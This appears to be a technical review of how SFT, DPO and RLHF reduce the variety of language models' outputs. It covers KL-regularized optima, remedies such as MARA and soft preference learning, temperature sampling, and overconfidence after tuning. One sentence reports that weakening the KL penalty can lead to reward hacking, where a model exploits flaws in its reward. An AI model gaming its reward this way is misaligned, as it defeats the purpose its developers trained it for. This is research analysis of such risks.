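A fairer test compares models with equal accuracy. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its written reasoning switched off each got about 49% right on one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7. This suggests that diversity has some value of its own, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

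Voting lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA compared with giving a single answer, because the questions invite common misconceptions and the most common answer was often one of them.

Karouzos and colleagues also used the test with reasoning switched off to check whether Think models give similar answers because they all reason at length in the same style. If so, a user could restore variety by asking for direct answers. They started each response with an empty reasoning block, so the model had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry, but diversity hardly changed on most tasks. On GSM8K it went from 0.051 to 0.052, far below the base model's 0.172. The narrowing is therefore mostly in the model's weights.

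The paper's own table shows that diversity on Reddit summaries doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, although the paper states that diversity did not recover on any task. Summaries of news articles also became more varied. Quality fell at the same time. The judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the references only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so at least some of the recovered variety probably consisted of bad summaries. These models had also not been trained to answer after an empty reasoning block, so the drop in quality may exaggerate how much they depend on reasoning.

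### The same model with and without preference training

The Olmo 3 results can't fully separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its examples, because the Think and Instruct lines used different data at both SFT and DPO. An earlier experiment by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, comes closer to separating them. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. They used several preference methods and measured the variety of 16 summaries per prompt.

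The embedding-based diversity score fell from 0.46 after SFT on Reddit summaries to 0.24 after DPO on human preferences between Reddit summaries, so DPO removed nearly half of the diversity that SFT had left. The score was 0.32 after ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred answer with a preference term in a single loss. DPO also made the summaries much better, according to an AI judge that preferred them to the human references 90% of the time on Reddit posts, up from 60% after SFT alone, and 58% of the time on news articles, up from 36%.

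This agrees with what Kirk and colleagues found in summarization, though they studied RLHF rather than DPO. But the DPO model received more training than the SFT model, so an ideal experiment would include a third model with an equal amount of extra SFT.

The training examples affected diversity as well as the training method. When Karouzos and colleagues mixed news articles into the SFT data and used no preference training, the diversity score was 0.31 instead of 0.46, a difference about two thirds as large as the drop after DPO. Synthetic preferences narrowed the answers most. For each news article, the researchers labeled a larger model's summary as preferred and the original summary as rejected. Models trained on these pairs with DPO and similar methods that learn from a fixed set of examples scored only 0.07 to 0.08.

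Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses". This template, with its usual follow-up phrases, appeared in about 10% of the student's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only 0.2% of the human ones. The student had copied the larger model's phrasing. The judge didn't penalize the repetition because each summary was fluent when read alone.

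Reinforcement learning on the same synthetic preferences preserved much more variety than DPO did. PPO, the algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, scored 0.22 for diversity, and GRPO, which grades each answer against others to the same prompt, scored 0.25. GRPO's summaries were no worse than DPO's, with a win rate on news articles of 80% compared with 79%. A result for DPO therefore does not necessarily apply to all preference fine-tuning, though these diversity results cover only one model and one kind of task.

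### SFT without preference training

If SFT alone can narrow a model, the effect should appear in models that have had no preference training. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, three of which (OLMo 2, Mistral and Pythia) had only learned to predict text. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a common set of instructions with example answers, and had it continue short stories and respond to brief writing prompts. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between a model's answers from 0 to 100, so a higher score means less variety.

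Overlap rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, while quality rose in all 12. For the three models with no earlier fine-tuning, overlap at least roughly doubled on stories and more than tripled on writing prompts. Mistral's story overlap, for example, rose from 11.4 to 22.5, and its quality score from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. Overlap fell slightly for Qwen 3 8B on stories. That model was a poor starting point for measuring SFT because it had already undergone other post-training and kept producing step-by-step reasoning instead of continuing the story.

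This seems to conflict with the Olmo 3 story results, in which variety of wording rose after training, but the two measures count different things. Self-BLEU measures overlap between answers. The Olmo 3 score pools the word sequences from all the answers, so a base model that repeats itself within one story also scores low. Training could reduce that repetition and still make the stories more alike.

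SFT does not have to narrow a model this much. Klypa and Cherednichenko repeated the training on the same data with a different loss function, which gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly and discourages it from putting too much probability on one token. Mistral's story overlap was then 12.7, close to the original 11.4, and its quality score was 4.6 instead of 4.8.

The training examples can make an even larger difference. As Dierking and colleagues noted, training on a single target answer per prompt rewards a model for always giving that answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested training on many people's answers instead. The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on real responses to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a survey question with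 a list of options. They then measured how often two of a model's answers matched, and compared that with how often two people from the group agreed.

Three of the four models began with answers that were too uniform, with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. They also matched people's answers more closely, so they had not simply become more random. Training on too few examples could make answers more uniform. On one American survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 before coming back down with more data.

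A second experiment used programs that people had submitted as solutions to coding problems. This time, before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, and the two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike. Fine-tuning moved all four models toward the human level of variety.

The paper also explains mathematically why more data should help. Let $C$ again be the collision probability, and let KL be the divergence from the target distribution to the model:

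$$|C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{target}}| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})}$$

This divergence measures how much worse the model predicts the target's answers than a perfect predictor would. The KL penalty in RLHF is different because it compares the model with its own earlier version. SFT works by reducing this prediction error, and if the divergence falls to 0.01, the two values of $C$ can differ by at most 0.1. This limit is useful for survey questions, where an answer is a single choice. In long texts, the small errors at each token add up, and once the total reaches 1, the formula no longer limits how much the two values can differ.

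A model trained on limited data can be too repetitive or too varied. A small sample overrepresents some answers by chance, and a model that learns those inflated frequencies will repeat these answers too often. But a model that starts out spreading its probability almost evenly may be too varied because it has not yet learned which answers are common. Both errors occurred when researchers trained thousands of small models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew.

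These results mean that SFT tends to make a model's answers as varied as its training examples, if there are enough of them, and that narrowing in an instruction-tuned model is at least partly reversible. But the models trained on one kind of question with plenty of human data, and the experiments did not test whether answers to other kinds of questions also became more varied.

### How much to charge to preference fine-tuning

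DPO's share of the narrowing depends on whether one counts from the base model or from the SFT model. In the Olmo 3 Think line, SFT and DPO together removed 66 points of diversity, and DPO accounts for 4 of them. In the Instruct line, it accounts for 23 of 61, or about 38%. But DPO can only remove diversity that earlier stages have left. It removed about 10% of the SFT checkpoint's diversity in the Think line and 37% in the Instruct line. For Llama 3.1 summaries of Reddit posts, it removed 48%.

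Preference fine-tuning narrows models beyond what SFT does, but by very different amounts. The evidence is strongest for summarization, where it comes from three model families and both RLHF and DPO, and weaker elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues found no clear effect in instruction following, and on school math problems DPO made the Olmo 3 Instruct model's answers more varied but the Think model's slightly less varied. These results don't show how much of the loss matters. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models can produce more usable variety even as they repeat themselves more.

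These percentages may not hold for other models. The stage-by-stage figures come from one model family at one size, which is small by current standards, and larger models may behave differently. Olmo 3's preference pairs came mostly from other models, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of human judgments. No Olmo 3 line went through SFT and RLVR without DPO. Leaving out DPO might only have moved the loss of variety to the next stage, since the Think and Instruct lines lost theirs at different stages but finished only 4 points apart.

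The most informative way to judge a particular model is to compare the checkpoints immediately before and after preference fine-tuning, using the same prompts and scoring correctness separately. If the developer has released only the base and final models, a large gap in variety between them is a reason to examine the SFT data at least as closely as the preference data. A model trained on the outputs of one or two teachers may have lost most of its variety before preference fine-tuning.

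## Why preference optimization favors few answers, and what counters it

RLHF and DPO can narrow a model's answers even when training works as intended, because their shared objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Disagreements among raters and their preference for familiar text also affect which answers become most likely. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

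### The optimum of the training objective

For one prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the model in training. The RLHF objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The distribution that makes this as large as possible is

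$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$, and substitute that into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

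The first term doesn't depend on the model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective peaks at $\pi = \pi^*$. DPO has the same optimum because it is derived from the same objective.

Comparing two answers removes $Z$ as well:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

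Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely under the reference model, and A's reward is 0.1 higher. Under the reward model's formula, judges would prefer A only 52.5% of the time. But the optimal policy produces A about 7 times as often as B at β = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.01.

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the starting odds don't change. If the reference model favors one answer over another by 9 to 1, the odds stay 9 to 1 at every value of β. The reference model in RLHF is usually the SFT model, so equal rewards would preserve any narrowness that SFT caused.

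GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive both results in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and conclude that a model can collapse because it has solved the training problem correctly. They also show why β is a poor control for diversity. If the odds against a rare answer are 9 to 1, they become even once its reward is higher by β ln 9, which is 0.11 at β = 0.05 and 0.02 at β = 0.01. A smaller β helps rare answers that are slightly better, but it hurts those that are slightly worse and doesn't affect those that are equally good.

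### Adjusting rewards so that good answers tie

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. The training software samples a batch of answers and picks out those whose reward reaches a chosen threshold. Among these it finds the anchor, $z$, which is the answer with the highest probability under the reference model. Every good answer $y$ then gets a new reward, while the rest keep their old ones:

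$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. In the 9-to-1 example at β = 0.05, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.11, which makes the two answers equally likely.

In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to print 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary objective, the model ended up printing only one number in all but one run. That number was usually 1, which the starting model already favored. With MARA, the model printed both numbers about equally often in many runs and still learned the required format.

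The training process must have added some narrowing in these collapses beyond what the optimum explains. Equal rewards should have left the starting odds unchanged, yet some runs settled on the number that was less likely under the starting model.

The results were more mixed on open-ended requests from real users. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model, using MARA or one of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO or RLOO. The table gives the results on a separate test set, where a second reward model scored quality.

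| | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved quality and variety of wording, but variety of meaning stayed below its starting level. This may be because MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts, and many different texts can express the same idea. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the gain in the last row is large enough to take seriously. On a molecule-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but a coarser count of structural types fell from 67 to 59.

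The reversed penalty in the last row measures the divergence from the reference model to the model being trained, so it is large when the trained model rarely gives answers that the reference model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that answers with equal rewards still keep their starting odds under this penalty, contrary to many researchers' expectation that it would preserve variety by itself. The reversed penalty without MARA also did poorly in the test with two numbers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes other replacements for the usual penalty in RLVR. According to *SAGE* (2026), another paper on RLVR, weakening or replacing the penalty can raise pass@k, but it often makes training unstable, lowers first-attempt accuracy or leads to reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward.

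### Does the KL penalty guarantee coverage?

One objection is that the KL penalty makes collapse impossible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof. If the reference model assigns positive probability to every possible answer, as language models do, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is positive for every answer, so every answer also has positive probability at the optimum.

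The proof is sound, but a positive probability can be far too small to matter. At odds of 22,000 to 1, a sample of 100 answers has less than a 0.5% chance of including the rarer one. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 produces odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1. Many systems also drop the least likely tokens before sampling, which can remove a rare answer altogether.

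Training may also never reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this problem for RLVR with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up proportionally. This would be an excellent result, since the model would always be right and would lose none of its correct answers. But a network may be unable to represent the filtered model, because doing so would require coordinating its choices at every point where correct answers diverge. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier and earns the same reward.

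Dymetman shows the effect in a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the starting model gets about 35% right. The model in training chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so when it writes the last token it has no access to the first. As β falls, it settles on sequences that simply repeat one token:

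| β | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) |

The filtered model would give about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single token. After training at low β, the model almost never produces them.

Modern language models can represent far more than this small model, so the example is evidence that the mechanism exists but little evidence of how large its effect is in practice. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction. However, a version of the small model that could represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed at low β, apparently because training pushed it so strongly toward correct answers early on. This result and the collapses in GX-Chen and colleagues' two-number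 test suggest that training can destroy variety even when the optimum would keep it.

RLVR recipes without a KL penalty lack even the theoretical guarantee, because every distribution over correct answers earns the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximizing average reward itself causes models to collapse onto few outcomes, and proposes scaling each outcome's reward inversely with its probability to correct this.

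Dymetman's remedy is distribution matching, which trains the model directly toward the filtered model and penalizes it for missing correct answers. In the small example, the best match by this standard kept far more variety but was correct only about 39% of the time, barely above the initial 35%. A larger model might lose less accuracy, but the example shows that coverage and reliability can conflict when a model can't represent the filtered model.

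A cheaper precaution is to avoid setting β lower than the task requires. If the reference model is right a share $A$ of the time and the developer wants a share $\mu$, the formula for the optimum gives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{1-A}{A}}$$

To reach a target of 90% correct answers, β should be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Using β = 0.05 in both cases would push much harder toward correctness than the target requires and increase the risk of collapse. This calculation only works for rewards of 0 or 1, and training may miss the target for the reasons above.

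### Amplifying the majority of raters

Preference data brings a further problem when raters disagree. Suppose that 60% of them prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, with both equally likely at the start. A reward model that fits these judgments gives A a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The optimum divides this gap by β, so at β = 0.1 the odds in favor of A are

$$e^{0.41/0.1} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 58$$

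A model trained to the optimum would give answer A about 98% of the time. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, in general, the optimal model gives each answer with probability proportional to its share of the raters raised to the power 1/β. β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100. If raters split 80/20 and β is 0.1, the model would give the minority's answer about once in a million responses.

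The same arithmetic applies to style. If raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the trained model may use it nearly every time.

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one coefficient. It rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, which is the entropy $H(\pi)$, and it penalizes answers that are unlikely under the reference model, which is the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each job its own coefficient:

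$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For two answers, the optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. In the 60/40 example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the majority answer's share from 98% to 88%. Raising α to 1 lowers it to 60%, the same as the share of raters who prefer that answer.

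An exact match is not always desirable. In the data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error. If a 60/40 split arises because 40% of the raters missed a mistake, amplifying the majority improves the model. A high α also weakens the reference model's influence, and that influence helps keep the text coherent. The researchers got the best results with intermediate values of α.

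A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with soft preference learning gave a better tradeoff between quality and diversity than a DPO model sampled at higher temperatures. This held for all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and for six of the nine when sampling rules that drop unlikely tokens were added.

In a separate test on math problems, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium ones. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84 attempts. The method therefore suits hard problems where a program can check many attempts, but it requires retraining and offers little to someone who wants one reliable answer.

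### Raters' liking for familiar text

Raters can favor typical answers even when they have no reason to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and attribute it to people's preference for the familiar, which is well known in psychology. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarizes the evidence that raters tend to choose answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers are matched on correctness. Collecting more judgments doesn't help, because a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would also learn this bias.

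The formula for the optimum shows how much a slight bias could matter. Suppose that familiarity adds $c \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward. The optimum then contains the factor

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + c/\beta}$$

With $c$ and β both at 0.05, the exponent is 2, so a 9-to-1 imbalance becomes 81 to 1. Halving the temperature would have the same effect. Yet the raters' bias would be almost impossible to notice. If two answers were equally good but one was nine times as likely under the reference model, raters would pick the more likely one only 53% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the real bias may be larger or smaller.

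*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for a set of answers, with a probability for each, in one reply. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that the probabilities added little. The table shows two models' scores on NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts, with 50 answers per prompt, as a share of the highest possible score. The score is the total quality of all the different answers.

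| Instruction | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all the answers you can think of | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with a probability for each | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| The original verbalized sampling prompt | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Verbalized sampling did better in a few cases. On simple questions with a known set of answers, such as the days of the week, asking for probabilities as well raised Llama's coverage from 88.6% to 89.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's. The comparison covers only two fairly old models, but it suggests most of the benefit comes from asking for many answers at once.

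A model that lists its answers can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, but the answers tend to be worse. In a test on requests from real users, the researchers picked one of 18 open models at random for each request and collected 50 answers. Asking for one answer at a time produced an average of 13.7 different answers with a mean quality of 4.9 out of 10, while asking for a list produced 27.8 with a mean quality of 3.7. Answers later in a list were worse than earlier ones, and on the handwritten prompts, listed answers were about a third as long as single ones. Lists therefore work well for titles and quick ideas, but someone who wants several good essays will probably get better results by requesting them separately.

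### Why raising the temperature fails

Higher temperatures can't reliably undo the narrowing because they also favor invalid tokens, a problem that Banayeeanzade and colleagues trace to two causes.

The first is the shape of the distribution, in which a few tokens hold most of the probability and a very large number of unlikely ones share the rest. Suppose that one valid token has 90%, ten other valid tokens share 9.9%, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 0.1%. At temperature 2, each token's probability becomes proportional to its square root. The ten less likely valid tokens rise to about 19% in total, but the invalid ones rise to 62% because there are so many of them.

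The second cause is that some invalid tokens often rank above valid ones, so cutting off the unlikely tokens before sampling can't reliably solve this problem. To test which tokens were valid, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took the possible next tokens at a point in an answer, had the model complete the text after each one, and had a judge model check whether the result made sense. Valid and invalid tokens alternated far down the ranking, so every cutoff either removed valid tokens or let in invalid ones. The problem grew worse over successive tokens, and larger models were only slightly better.

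The researchers then estimated how much variety better filtering could recover. They sampled the first two tokens only from those already judged valid, then let the model continue normally. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best of the usual cutoff rules and 0.25 with no cutoff. This filter needs too much computation for everyday use, but the result suggests that the model can still produce varied, valid answers that ordinary sampling misses.

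The model's ranking of tokens isn't always the problem. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to name a random US state, it ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A cutoff that kept exactly the right number of tokens, combined with a suitable temperature, gave perfect validity and diversity. The usual cutoff rules did worse because the right number changes from one token to the next and those rules can't determine it.

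Small losses of diversity also multiply as an answer gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the valid tokens rank first and probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If nearly every answer must be valid, the effective number of answers is at most about $2^{-m}$ times the number of valid ones, where $m$ is the number of points at which the model has a choice. With ten such points, the limit is about 0.1% of the valid answers.

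Soft preference learning avoids part of this problem by adjusting the probabilities of whole answers. The ratio α/β acts like a temperature but leaves the ranking of complete answers unchanged, so a coherent story that was more likely than a garbled one remains more likely. In Slocum and colleagues' examples, a DPO model at temperature 1.4 began a story about a doctor and drifted into fragments of code. Soft preference learning with a ratio of 2 produced varied, readable stories with some plot errors.

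Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not identify which stage of training produces these faults. Their findings explain why changes to sampling have limited effect, but do not show that preference fine-tuning causes the faults.

### Other remedies and their costs

Several other remedies promote variety without targeting a particular cause.

| Remedy | How it adds variety | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse preference optimization | Treats rare, good answers as the preferred ones | Many samples per prompt, and a measure of diversity |
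| Diversity rewards | Pay for answers that differ from the others | A similarity judge in the training loop, whose errors the model can exploit |
| Distribution matching | Trains toward a chosen spread of answers | Data or a checker to define the target, and sometimes lower accuracy |
| Annotation-conditioned training | Lets users vary a label to vary the answer | Labeled training data, and well-chosen labels |
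| Combining base and tuned models | Uses the base model for some of the output | Running two models, and more errors from the base model |

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss function but changes how developers choose the preference pairs. The model generates a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst. This method instead pairs the most unusual high-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with the most common low-scoring answer, as the rejected one. A threshold controls how far the chosen answer's score may fall below the best, and setting it to zero restores ordinary DPO.

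They tested the method on a request for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Compared with DPO, the method increased the variety of these attributes by up to 45.6% and improved quality scores. On creative writing, it increased diversity by 74.6% with similar win rates.

The first result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because in the most successful version the researchers favored answers with rare names, cities and jobs, then measured how many different names, cities and jobs appeared. A model trained this way may not give more varied answers in other respects. The method also needs many samples. For the task of suggesting keywords for a story, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 5,000 training prompts.

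Developers can also include diversity in the reward itself, which GX-Chen and colleagues list among earlier attempts to prevent collapse. The effect depends on how they combine it with quality. Suppose a familiar but good answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.1 for novelty, while original nonsense scores 0 and 1. Adding the scores puts the nonsense ahead, by 1 to 0.9. Multiplying them gives the nonsense 0 and the familiar answer 0.08, while a fully novel answer with a quality of 0.7 would earn 0.7. Multiplication is safer, but it still needs a reliable judge of novelty. A judge that scored novelty mainly by wording would reward the model for rephrasing one idea.

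Distribution matching is most practical where the right spread of answers is known. SFT on real survey responses, for example, can teach a model the range of views in a population. Matching is harder to apply to stories or research ideas, where nobody has a complete sample of good answers.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) explores annotation-conditioned training, which attaches descriptions to the training text so that the model learns to produce different text for different descriptions. The variety of the answers then depends on the variety of the descriptions, so always using the same description could make the answers less varied again.

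The simplest way to combine a base model with its tuned version is to send a fixed share of requests to the base model. Unlike a KL penalty, this guarantees a useful minimum of coverage. If the base model handles 20% of requests, an answer it gives 10% of the time will appear at least 2% of the time overall, however narrow the tuned model is. But users also get the base model's errors in that 20% of answers, so the method works best when a program or a person can discard the bad ones. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* switches between the two models within an answer, which could combine the base model's variety with the tuned model's polish. This loses the guarantee, because text from either model can lead away from an answer the other would have given.

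Different tuned models can also complement one another. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* trained a small classifier to choose the most suitable of 18 open models for each request. This raised coverage from 23.8% for the best single model to 26.3%, but answering took two to three times as long, largely because the classifier often chose bigger models. The best single model overall was OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest, which gave 42.6 different answers out of 50 with an average quality of 3.0. GPT-5.4 gave only 27 different answers, with an average quality of 4.7, and its coverage was 21.1%. GPT-5.4 would still be the better choice for someone who reads only the first few answers.

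## Checking calibration after preference fine-tuning

Someone who reads only one answer needs to know how far to trust it. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers who compare base models with their tuned versions consistently find that the tuned versions are overconfident, though how overconfident depends on how they measure confidence.

### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its confidence is off by 25 points. Real models give answers at many levels of confidence, so evaluators usually sort the answers into ten bins by confidence. They find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

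$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. In the example every answer falls in one bin, so the ECE is 0.25. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this score. It depends on where the evaluator draws the bins, and a model can get a perfect score by using its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

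The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Many papers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The table compares three hypothetical models that each get 70 of 100 questions right.

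| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Only the last model would help a user decide which answers to check. Real models can also have a low ECE without being useful in this way. In one experiment in *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.023 with an AUROC of 0.508.

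### Three readings of confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them, and longer answers are less probable. Researchers therefore often average the probability over the tokens, but the average reflects how predictable the wording is as well as the model's confidence in the fact.

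Another way to measure a model's confidence is by how much its sampled answers agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled several answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning using another model, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. A lower temperature would increase agreement without adding any knowledge.

An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is the only one of these measures an ordinary user can see. In a related method, P(True), the evaluator shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

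Calibration results for one measure of a model's confidence may not hold for another. This matters most for the common claim that base models are well calibrated. Their answer probabilities are well calibrated, and agreement among their samples often is too, but the percentages they state are not.

### Before and after tuning

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the loss of calibration after post-training widely known. It plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, and the model was much better calibrated before. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

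Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Their RLHF models looked miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on several tests. RLHF seems mainly to have exaggerated the confidence these models already had.

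More recent results look worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. They took each model's most likely answer and used the average probability of its tokens as the model's confidence. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Model | ECE, base → tuned | Wrong answers at 95% confidence or more | Share of all answers at that confidence that were wrong |
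|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold. It rose partly because the tuned models gave far more high-confidence answers, including correct ones. The last column is more useful to someone who accepts any answer above 95% confidence. Among those answers, the error rate rose roughly three- to tenfold.

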